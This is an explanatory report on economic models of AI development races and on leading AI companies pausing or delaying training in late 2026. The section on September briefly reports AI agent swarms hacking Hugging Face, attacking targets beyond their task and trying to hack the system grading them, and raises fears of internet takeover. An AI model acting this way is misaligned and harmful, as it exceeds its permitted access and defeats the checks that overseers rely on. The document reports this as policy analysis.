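The standard model of a contest, which goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, works like a raffle. Each firm's chance of winning is its share of the total spending, and the losers don't get their money back. A firm keeps adding money until another dollar raises its expected winnings by only a dollar. With n identical rivals and a prize of V, each spends

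V × (n − 1) / n²

In one model of a race, two firms competing for a $1 trillion prize spend $250 billion each. Four firms spend $187.5 billion each, or $750 billion in total, and ten firms spend $900 billion in total. Each firm's expected profit falls from $250 billion with two firms to $10 billion with ten.

Spending is proportional to the prize, so a prize ten times as large attracts ten times the money. That part of Russell's argument holds up well. But the prize, V, is the difference between what the winner and the loser get, which can be much smaller than the value of the technology. If the winner gets $1 trillion and the runner-up gets $400 billion, two firms compete for the $600 billion difference and spend $150 billion each.

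Spending also depends on how much it improves a firm's odds of winning. If a firm has to quadruple its spending to double its odds against a rival, each of the two firms spends $125 billion instead of $250 billion. A lead also reduces spending. If one firm's dollar does as much as four of its rival's, each spends $160 billion and the stronger firm wins four times out of five.

In patent race models from the 1980s, firms can see each other's progress, and a firm that falls behind may give up because more spending is unlikely to win it the patent. Naudé and Dimitri (2018) reach a similar result for AI in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*. They find that only the most competitive teams take part in the race, and they expect that there will never be very many teams.

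The formula can also be used to estimate the prize from what rivals spend. Five equal rivals together spend 80 percent of the prize, V. If five such rivals spent the $9 trillion that Van Nieuwerburgh expects to go into American AI by 2032, the prize would be about $11 trillion. The real prize is probably smaller, because much of that money buys computers that would earn money no matter who was ahead.

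### Taking care or rushing

Spending wastes money, but it doesn't by itself put anyone in danger. A game with two firms adds a risk of disaster. Each firm can take care or rush. If both take care, they split the prize, V. If only one rushes, it wins V, but with a chance p of a disaster in which nobody gets the prize and each firm loses L. If both rush, each is equally likely to win, and the risk of disaster is still p.

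The table shows what a firm can expect, in billions of dollars, when V and L are both $1 trillion.

| Choices | Risk of disaster 10% | Risk of disaster 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Both take care | 500 | 500 |
| It rushes, its rival takes care | 800 | 400 |
| It takes care, its rival rushes | −100 | −300 |
| Both rush | 350 | 50 |

Against a careful rival, rushing pays if (1 − p)V − pL is more than V/2, which is the same as

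p < V / (2(V + L))

The limit is 25 percent when L equals V, and about 45 percent when V is ten times L.

If the rival rushes, a firm always does better by rushing too, because a careful firm would face the same chance of losing L with no chance of winning the prize.

At a 10 percent risk, each firm rushes regardless of what it expects the other to do, and both end up with $350 billion instead of $500 billion. This is a prisoner's dilemma. At a 30 percent risk, each firm rushes if it expects the other to and stays careful otherwise, so both can stay careful as long as they trust each other. This is a coordination problem, which is much easier to solve because neither firm wants to break an agreement that the other keeps. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 forum post that lets readers enter their own probability of catastrophe, also disputes the usual label.

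The claim that a firm always does better by rushing when its rival rushes assumes that a second rushing firm adds no danger. If each firm's system could cause a disaster independently, staying careful would lower the total risk. Rushing would then be the better choice only if p were below V / (V + 2L), or one third when L equals V.

### The prize compared with the loss

The limits above depend on the gain from winning relative to what the firm itself would lose, so they don't change if V and L both become ten times as large.

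| Prize compared with the firm's own loss | Highest risk at which rushing pays against a careful rival |
|---|---|
| A tenth as large | 4.5% |
| Equal | 25% |
| 10 times as large | 45% |
| 20 times as large | 48% |
| 100 times as large | 49.5% |

The highest risk a firm will accept never exceeds 50 percent, because a careful firm already expects half the prize. Once the prize is much larger than the loss, increasing it further hardly changes that limit. A company with $1 trillion to lose that expected to capture 1 percent of $1 quadrillion would rush at risks of up to 45 percent. If it expected to capture 2 percent, the limit would rise only to 48 percent, although its spending in the raffle model would double.

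Under limited liability, shareholders can lose what they invested but don't have to pay for damage beyond what the company owns, so the prize can easily exceed the company's potential loss. Suppose a disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, and a company worth $1 trillion is chasing a prize of $10 trillion. If the company had to bear the whole cost, it would rush against a careful rival only if the risk of disaster were below 4.5 percent. Since it can lose only $1 trillion, it would rush at risks up to 45 percent.

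A company with a large business outside AI has more to lose than a start-up whose whole value depends on winning. Limited liability also doesn't protect anyone's life, so executives who believed a disaster might kill them and their families would stand to lose far more than their shares.

### When everyone shares the disaster

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the size of a shared disaster may not deter anyone. Each of two players chooses whether to deploy an AI system first or follow. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss whoever deployed it, so the loss cancels out when a player compares leading with following.

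Suppose deployment costs $100 billion, the system has an even chance of being safe, and the follower gets nothing. In Tan's model, a player then deploys as soon as a safe system would be worth $200 billion. If a disaster would cost each player $1 trillion, deploying makes money on average only when a safe system is worth more than $1.2 trillion. If it would cost each player $10 trillion, that threshold rises to $10.2 trillion, but the players still deploy at $200 billion. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

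The loss cancels out only because Tan assumes that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. This corresponds to facing a rival who rushes in the game above. Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which players choose before the race begins. In that model, restraint becomes stable once the loss from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first.

Smaller disasters, such as a leak of customers' records, mostly hurt the company responsible. A more careful rival can then pick up its customers, so safety can help a firm win. Suppose that when both firms rush, each is equally likely to launch first, and a failed launch costs that firm L and gives its rival the market. Rushing against a rival that also rushes is then worthwhile only if the risk of failure p is below V / (2V + L). When L equals V, neither firm would rush at a risk above one third, whatever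 it expected its rival to do.

Several evolutionary models, in which players copy whatever strategy has been doing better, also assume that the danger is private. In *To regulate or not* (2019) and *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), developers choose in every round whether to follow safety precautions. Ignoring them is faster, but a developer that does so may lose everything it has gained. Two safe developers finish together and share the prize. If ignoring precautions makes a developer one and a half times as fast as a safe rival, it wins the whole prize in two thirds of the time. Leaving aside the smaller income earned along the way, it gains more per round on average than if both were safe, unless its risk of losing everything exceeds two thirds. The size of the prize again does not affect this threshold, because the developer is risking the prize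 itself.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on AI races starts from. Teams in the model can choose any level of safety, and the paper examines what happens when they know more or less about each other.

Each of n teams has a capability, a random number between 0 and µ (mu), and picks a safety level between 0, no precautions, and 1, complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works rather than causing a disaster. A high µ means that capability matters more than cutting corners. At µ = 2, the gap in capability between two teams can be as much as twice the most a team could gain by dropping all its precautions.

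A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues solve the model for three states of knowledge.

**Nobody knows any capabilities, even their own.** If a team lowers its safety level s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cost is a slightly higher chance of disaster if the team would have won anyway, which happens one time in n. The two sides balance at

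s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. Five teams with full enmity and µ = 2 choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster.

When each team knows only its own capability, its safety level is that capability divided by (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Less capable teams choose lower safety levels, but the most capable team still wins.

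When every team has full information, only the gap between the top two teams matters. The leader takes as much care as it can without making it worthwhile for the second team to cut its own safety far enough to win. The leader's safety level is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3, its AI is safe 30 percent of the time at full enmity and 60 percent of the time at half that enmity.

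The table gives the chance of disaster from these formulas when µ is 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Whenever there is some risk, more enmity between teams raises it. Adding teams usually raises it too, except when skill matters a lot and teams know only their own capability. In that case, with skill weighted at µ = 5 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to 1.3 percent, because with more teams the winner is more likely to be a strong one that doesn't need to cut corners on safety.

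Knowledge raises the risk because some teams learn that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Ignorance is always safest in the model. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, but if µ is 1 and two teams have an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 42 percent with public knowledge and 56 percent when each team knows only its own capability.

### Where the prize enters

Armstrong and colleagues fix the prize at 1, so their model can't show directly what a bigger prize does. If every outcome were worth ten times as much, the teams would behave the same way.

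The prize can still enter through enmity. Suppose a company has an existing business worth B, which it keeps if a rival wins and loses in a disaster. Winning adds a prize of V. On the model's scale from disaster to success, enmity is then

e = V / (V + B)

If L in the two-firm game is the loss of this business, the highest risk at which rushing is worthwhile is half of this fraction. When the prize equals the existing business, e is 0.5, and when the prize is ten times as large, e is 0.91. For five teams that know nothing about capabilities, with µ at 2, that increase in e raises the risk of disaster from 20 to 56 percent. An infinite prize would raise it only to 60 percent.

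But for a company that would lose its existing customers to the winner, as a search company might, losing the race is about as bad as a disaster. Its e is therefore close to 1 whether general-purpose AI is worth trillions or quadrillions.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of two countries, similarly separates the technology's value from the advantage of winning. A country that wins safely gets 1, and one that loses safely gets 1 minus the winner's advantage. If the loser receives most of the benefits, there is little to race for, however valuable the technology is.

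### Luck, laggards and safer technology

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck, so a lead only improves the odds of winning. They find that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more, since cutting corners improves the odds less when luck decides much of the outcome.

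Luck also affects whether it is safer for rivals to know each other's positions. Rivals compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut more corners when they learn that they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are nearly decisive. In less decisive races, openness is often safer. The risk is also higher if a loser's system can cause a disaster, partly because weaker teams take less care and each team relies on the others to be careful.

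Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a race between two states that gradually learn about a technology. In each period, each state can deploy it or wait. The most powerful version a state can build gives it the best chance of winning but is also the most likely to cause a disaster. Winning is worth 0, losing −e and a disaster −1.

How the state that is behind behaves depends on enmity and the size of the gap. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard has little chance even when it cuts corners, it holds back, and the race is safer than a close one. If enmity is high and the laggard is nearly as capable as the leader, it gambles, and the danger falls if it catches up. The authors compare this second laggard to a runner who is just far enough behind to win only by cheating.

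In the same model, a safer technology can lead to more disasters. In one example with low enmity, neither state uses the most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is above about 20 percent, and both always use it if the chance is below about 17 percent. Reducing that chance from 21 to 16 percent can therefore raise the overall risk of disaster, although further reductions eventually lower it.

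Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, find that when the rewards for leading are high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between their capabilities is of certain sizes.

There is a little experimental evidence on laggards. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players in a short race took more unsafe steps when they were behind. The researchers hadn't planned that analysis, so the result needs to be replicated. The experiment varied the risk but not the incentive to win, so it doesn't show whether a bigger prize makes people more reckless. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), AI models played the same kind of game and chose more extreme strategies than people did.

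### Races that last for years

Companies decide repeatedly whether to keep developing AI, rather than choosing a safety level once. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep improving a technology until they stop for good. Each improvement raises a firm's profits, partly at its rival's expense, but also raises the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

A firm continues as long as the percentage gain in profit from the next step exceeds the risk that the step causes a disaster. Multiplying all profits by ten doesn't change the firm's decision, because the gain and the loss from a disaster both grow tenfold.

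With the numbers used in the paper's charts, better technology raises profits at a rate of 30 percent per period, and taking customers from an equally advanced rival adds another 50 percentage points. The risk of disaster starts at 20 percent per period and grows. Without rivalry, firms stop when the risk reaches 30 percent, and by then there is a 22 percent chance that a disaster has already happened. With rivalry, they can continue until the risk reaches 80 percent, which raises that chance to 78 percent. The share of profits that moves to the leading firm therefore has a large effect on how much risk firms take, but the total amount of profit has no effect.

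A bigger market can even make firms stop earlier. In another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the technology cuts production costs. Firms in a large market already earn good margins, so a further cost cut raises their profits by a smaller percentage, while a disaster would still eliminate all their profits.

These results assume that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. If firms find out slowly, one that stops first may lose ground for a long time before its rival responds, so both may race until disaster. Even when they find out immediately, they can race forever if the profit from each step always exceeds the danger.

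In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), firms can pause and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed, and there is danger only while the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. Both firms race if the danger is low and hold back without any outside rule if it is high, and in between either can happen. In the cautious outcome, a leader races to a chosen distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until that research or its rival catches up. Hidden progress makes this harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that ignorance keeps firms cautious, but in their model firms choose only once, whereas firms that respond to each other need to see each other's progress.

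In a disaster, these firms lose only their own profits, as they would under limited liability. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would hold back more easily if they also counted some of society's losses.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assigns numerical values to the prize's share of what is at stake. In the model, three companies ("labs" in the paper) divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and making AI more capable. One company wins a commercial prize, each also has its own business, and a disaster would destroy everything. The table shows what happens as the prize's share of the total grows.

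| Prize as a share of the labs' total value | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 8% | 49% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 75% | 95% | 81% |

The levels of risk are more inputs than findings. Gan took the 75 percent from a published scenario and set how strongly the prize motivates the labs so that they would spend half their computing power on making AI more capable. The pattern is more informative and matches the two-firm game. Moving from a quarter to a half has a large effect, while moving from a half to three quarters has a much smaller one, partly because the labs run out of computing power to shift.

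Gan also separates the prize from the labs' other reasons to hurry. Labs choosing one speed together would accept a month's delay if it lowered the total hazard by at least 0.25 percent. When they race, each lab requires a reduction of at least 8.3 percent. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 percentage points of that, and another 0.5 arises because each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed creates. The split depends on how dangerous AI is. Averaged over two ways of doing the calculation, the contest explains 65 percent of the extra risk from racing when the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent, and 44 percent when it is 25 percent.

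### More rivals

Researchers disagree about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous. In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent with two labs, 75 percent with three and 81 percent with four. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that adding firms shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though they expect building the technology to have negative value. Dziuda explained to UChicago News, in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

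Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had earlier reached the opposite conclusion with a different model, in which players compete through an activity that kills them all if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger arises when there are at least two competitors, and adding more makes them less reckless. All players choose the same level of activity even if they value the prize differently. If that holds for AI, a company that expects a small prize might take as much risk as one that expects a huge one.

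Both results can hold under their own assumptions. The raffle model shows one reason they might differ. With more rivals, each firm has a smaller chance of winning and so less to gain from another step, but firms together still spend more.

### Which assumptions fit AI

AI has had no single finish line so far, as Furman observes, and no one company dominates. This suggests a less decisive race, in which rivals have less reason to cut corners. The race would be more decisive if AI sped up AI research so much that a small lead kept growing.

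The assumption that only the winner's system is dangerous is also doubtful, because several companies run AI systems of nearly equal ability and a disaster could start with any of them. In race models that include this possibility, danger is greater overall, but a firm also has a better reason to be careful when its rivals are not.

Most of the models treat safety work purely as a burden on the firm that does it. That is roughly right for computing power, because a chip that runs safety tests can't train a new model at the same time. But some safety work attracts customers, since a bank won't use an assistant that invents account balances. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can bring AI to market too early, but also that firms may delay to learn from their rivals' experiments. These incentives encourage firms to prevent failures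 that customers would notice, but do little about dangers that appear only after a system is in wide use.

Companies see their rivals' products but not their unreleased models, so each company's progress is partly public and partly private. The cautious outcomes in Fudenberg and Koh's models require more openness.

The least realistic assumption may be that everyone agrees on the risk. Suppose the prize and the loss are equal in the two-firm game, and one company puts the risk at 40 percent and the other at 10 percent. The first would take care if its rival did, but the second would rush regardless. Knowing this, the first would rush too, so the more optimistic company determines how both behave.

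A company that trusts itself more than its rivals to build a safe system has another reason to hurry. Tan calls the extra value it places on winning the "saviour premium" and calculates it as the cost of a disaster multiplied by the difference in the chance of safety. If a company believes that its own system would be safe 60 percent of the time and its rival's 50 percent, and a disaster would cost it $1 trillion, winning is worth an extra $100 billion to it. The worse it thinks a disaster would be, the more it wants to win. Its rival may also believe that its own system would be safer.

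## What happened when the leading companies said they would slow down?

Some analysts and experts said in September 2026 that no leading AI company would slow down when a single release can change its valuation, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). This is Russell's magnet argument applied to particular firms. A little over two weeks earlier, the heads of four of those firms had said AI development should slow down. The firms' actions over the next three months are the closest test of the argument so far, but a rough one, because outsiders can't see how fast the companies had planned to go.

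### Nine hours in September

The statements came after AI models had repeatedly broken into real computer systems. OpenAI announced in July that its models had hacked the AI start-up Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta soon disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Then an Anthropic researcher resigned with a dire warning about the technology.

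On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next models. The second was the Hugging Face attack, which he saw as a warning. A swarm of agents had attacked targets unrelated to their task and had tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

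Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies keep training models but take enough time to align each one (make it behave as people intend) and to safeguard it, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. He committed Anthropic to giving evaluators the access an employee has, whatever its rivals did. The rest of his plan needed other companies and governments to agree on limits, first among democracies and then with authoritarian states.

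Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. He compares research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Bostrom argues for pausing late for the same reason.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman agreed at 12:30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed work. In an interview released the same day, Altman said OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do that work better as a private company.

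Objections came just as quickly. David Sacks, a former Trump official, highlighted the argument that slowing down would let adversaries catch up. He dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he said, the proposal was either an election-season stunt or a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies that helped to write them. Two days later President Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. By early November he was telling reporters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters.

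### What the companies did

| Date in 2026 | Steps that slow AI down | Releases and fundraising |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI pauses some training and holds back its largest run | |
| 12 September | Four company heads endorse pacing; OpenAI rules out a 2026 listing | |
| 22 September | | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| September | OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models | |
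| 28 September | OpenAI halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| 26 October | Anthropic discloses a training delay in its filing for a listing | Anthropic publishes that filing |
| Mid-October to 18 November | | Google releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| 19 November | | Anthropic lists its shares |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a delay of at least six weeks and a 14-day wait | |

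OpenAI began to slow down before anyone made a public pledge. In August it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also put its largest planned run on hold, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. It cited the Hugging Face attack and early signs that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety rules. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company also moved resources to safety.

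A further pause came in September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to work on safety and security. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed the pause on 30 November in a statement, *People must remain in control of the future*. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), they said that the pause had a "real competitive cost" and that they didn't know whether rivals followed comparable standards. On 28 September, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its own researchers raised safety concerns. Customers had the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so the delay lasted less than two months.

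Google sped up its releases instead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 releases between mid-October and 18 November. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models, titled its note on the last one "Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon". Hassabis and Musk had also endorsed pacing, but the only documented pauses were at OpenAI and Anthropic.

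Releases are a poor measure of whether anyone slowed down in September. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, so it must have done most of the work before he published it. If a company slowed its research in September, the effect would appear in the models it released months later. The releases do show that none of the three companies stopped selling new models for long.

### Six weeks and fourteen days

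Amodei announced Anthropic's own measures on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Amodei wanted to use the delay to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. No specific incident prompted the delay, and he said Anthropic would extend it if progress on safety was too slow.

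More than 100 technical employees at Anthropic moved from training and running models to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). That is roughly 2 percent of the company's approximately 5,300 employees, but a larger share of the teams that advance AI capabilities. Anthropic also paused the general release of some newer models until it gets better at detecting misuse, while continuing to sell its current products.

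Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, a six-week delay would use up nearly half its lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at six to twelve months at most, and six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that.

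The delay looks smaller when compared with the speed of progress. By METR's estimate, Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they were a year earlier. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks at double speed would bring 1.77 times as much progress as a full year at the old speed. Amodei had warned readers in September that progress would "still seem fast".

After training each new model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research that makes later models more capable, though it may use it for safety work during that time. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 14 days is far too short. He supposes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical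 level of capability, in which case the waits would add up to only 84 days.

The true delay would be shorter still, because researchers can keep using the previous model during the two weeks. If the new model would make their work a fifth faster, going without it for 14 days would set them back about three days. The delay would be longer if each model were a much bigger improvement on the last, which is the case that worries Amodei.

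Anthropic had also held back a model for much longer, keeping Claude Mythos from general release between February and June 2026. According to the sceptical software blog Tech Trenches, Amodei later wrote that the company probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic described safety work less confidently to investors. It said in its draft prospectus that new models increase usage and therefore revenue, and that a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases is part of staying at the frontier. It called the returns on safety spending uncertain but said it believed the market would reward trustworthy systems. The draft gave no figure for that spending, although Anthropic had said earlier that month that safety work used about 6 percent of its research computing in a sample week in July.

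In its public filing of 26 October, Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month to guard against theft. This is almost certainly the delay that Amodei announced five weeks later, though the filing mentions only security and his essay adds alignment. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic warned such pauses could delay revenue and leave it trailing its competitors. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warned its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures.

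Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings because investors may sue over one they left out, so the warnings are weak evidence of what Anthropic's managers expect. Still, risks take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in that of its rival SpaceX. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, told CBS News that Anthropic was asking investors to "fund a race" while admitting that capability could outpace safety (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

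The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic's filing presents pacing as something that works only if the whole industry does it, and says the company's business will lose to rivals if it doesn't "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI. The 14-day wait interrupts that loop, which may be why the wait is so short.

Anthropic's shares rose despite the delay, gaining 15.9 percent on 30 November to close at $106.45, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. That was 28 percent above the $83 at which the company had sold them eleven days earlier, although they had fallen below that price the week before, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026).

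The jump is weak evidence of what investors think a six-week delay costs. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the close that day, so index funds had to buy them regardless of what Amodei wrote. The shares were up 7 or 8 percent in the morning and rose by about as much again before the close. Investors had also known since October that the delay would last more than a month. They may have valued the promise of safer products, expected regulation that suits Anthropic, or cared about next quarter's sales, which the delay doesn't affect.

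### Why a company might choose to slow down

The simplest explanation is that the people in charge are worried. OpenAI stopped a rollout because of its own researchers' concerns, and Anthropic held Mythos back for four months, though both companies would have welcomed earlier sales. Even Ben Thompson, a business analyst who rejects the doomsday scenarios, believes safety concerns motivate the proposals.

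Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, argues that slowing down would also solve business problems. Models have improved faster than the products and companies around them, leaving gaps he calls overhangs. He once expected large profits for companies that sell both a model and the software that puts it to work, but he is now less sure, partly because Microsoft has built its own software that can switch between models from different suppliers. Slower model development would give the leading companies time to build products that customers find harder to leave.

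A shortage of computing power in the third quarter gave Anthropic a more immediate reason to welcome a pause. If it had planned to train the new model on chips that could also serve customers, starting in January would leave more of those chips for paying users over the winter. Neither point shows that Anthropic delayed training for commercial reasons, but each means the delay would cost the company less than it might seem.

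Sacks's suspicion of regulation has support from people with less at stake in American politics. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected that a few powerful labs in one country would agree on the limits for everyone, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. Mandatory tests and evaluators cost a small company about as much as a large one, so they burden newcomers most. Tech Trenches points to a draft bill, promoted by Anthropic in Congress, that would have overridden some state safety rules. Amodei has since said that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas.

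Anthropic partly passed Sacks's test, because no law required the delay or the 14-day wait. But a company that hoped for favourable rules could easily do both to look sincere, so these steps don't rule out his explanation.

It is also possible that companies slow down only when they are far enough ahead to give up some of their lead. Amodei makes a similar point about countries, writing that pacing in democracies "will be limited by the lead" American companies have over China. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team also slows down only when it has such a lead.

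The record fits this fairly well. OpenAI held back Astra during a quarter in which, by Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic was struggling to keep up with it. Anthropic announced its delay three weeks after releasing Fable 5.2, which Artificial Analysis ranked first. Google, whose Neon ranked third, sped up. However, a Google model open only to selected users had led the same ranking in late October, and that didn't lead to a pause.

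If this explanation is right, the pauses should shrink when rivals catch up. If the companies are pausing mainly because they worry about safety, the pauses should lengthen when tests find new problems, whoever is ahead. Anthropic's decision in January about whether to extend its delay will be an early chance to compare the two explanations.

### The race to the top

Amodei says Anthropic competes in a race it considers dangerous because he believes a successful company can pull its rivals toward safer practices, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt safety methods once Anthropic publishes them. He also asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. After a few recruits do this, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practices. Customers and the press sometimes have a similar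 effect.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Altman called it a "great idea" and said OpenAI would do the same, and the White House later recommended similar steps for the industry. The imitation was quick, but evaluators slow a company down only a little. The delay and the 14-day wait slow it down more, and Anthropic announced them too recently for anyone to know whether rivals will copy them.

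Amodei concedes that although a leading company has more influence, "being ahead also accelerates the field". Each better version of Claude shows rivals what is possible and gives their investors a reason to fund efforts to catch up. He thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy, and he points to occasions when the company gave up revenue or much of its lead.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic draws its rivals into two races, one toward safer practices and one toward superintelligence. That is a bad trade-off if the safest practices on offer are still inadequate, as Mowshowitz believes. Mowshowitz adds that a company doesn't have to lead for the strategy to work, and Amodei agrees that it works to some extent from behind, only less powerfully. They therefore disagree about how much more influence a company gains by leading and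 how much its lead speeds up the race, and nobody has measured either.

### What outsiders can check

As the blog Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and Anthropic alone decides when the safety work is good enough for it to begin. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even this critic believes the company postponed something. But a later start might not mean a later release, since Anthropic could use the six weeks to prepare better data or improve its training methods. The blog also complains that Amodei doesn't say anyone checks the 14-day wait, and that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

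Altman's definition of pacing has the same problem. He wrote in September that progress will stay rapid but "should be slower than it otherwise could be", and no published figure shows how fast it could otherwise be. Evaluators inside the companies could compare plans with what happened, and Anthropic has begun to work with some, but outsiders would still depend on what the companies let the evaluators publish.

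Models that companies hold back, such as Mythos and GPT-6.1 Astra, are better evidence of a slowdown than postponed starts, because customers can see that a model exists and that they can't buy it. These two cases are enough to reject the claim that no leading company would ever slow down, and they cast doubt on Russell's description of the momentum as unstoppable. They fit a weaker claim, that companies with a great deal to gain slow down for weeks or a few months and then carry on.

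The episode can't show that the size of the prize kept the pauses short. Anthropic and OpenAI have nearly equal valuations, so comparing them doesn't reveal what a smaller prize would have done. Comparing either with Google gives the race models little support. Google has the largest business outside AI, and so the most to lose in a disaster. In the two-firm game, that should make it the most careful of the three, but it was the one that released models faster. It may have been protecting its search business, or may have slowed work that it hasn't announced.

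Outsiders may soon have a better measure of progress, because OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity results over time, although it considers them commercially sensitive. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, and OpenAI calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. A flatter curve would be the first public sign of slower progress at a leading company, but scarce chips or harder research problems could also flatten it.

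## What would a country gain by getting to advanced AI first?

A country that got to general-purpose AI first might become richer or more powerful than its rivals. Politicians usually talk about both at once, but being first matters much less for wealth than for power.

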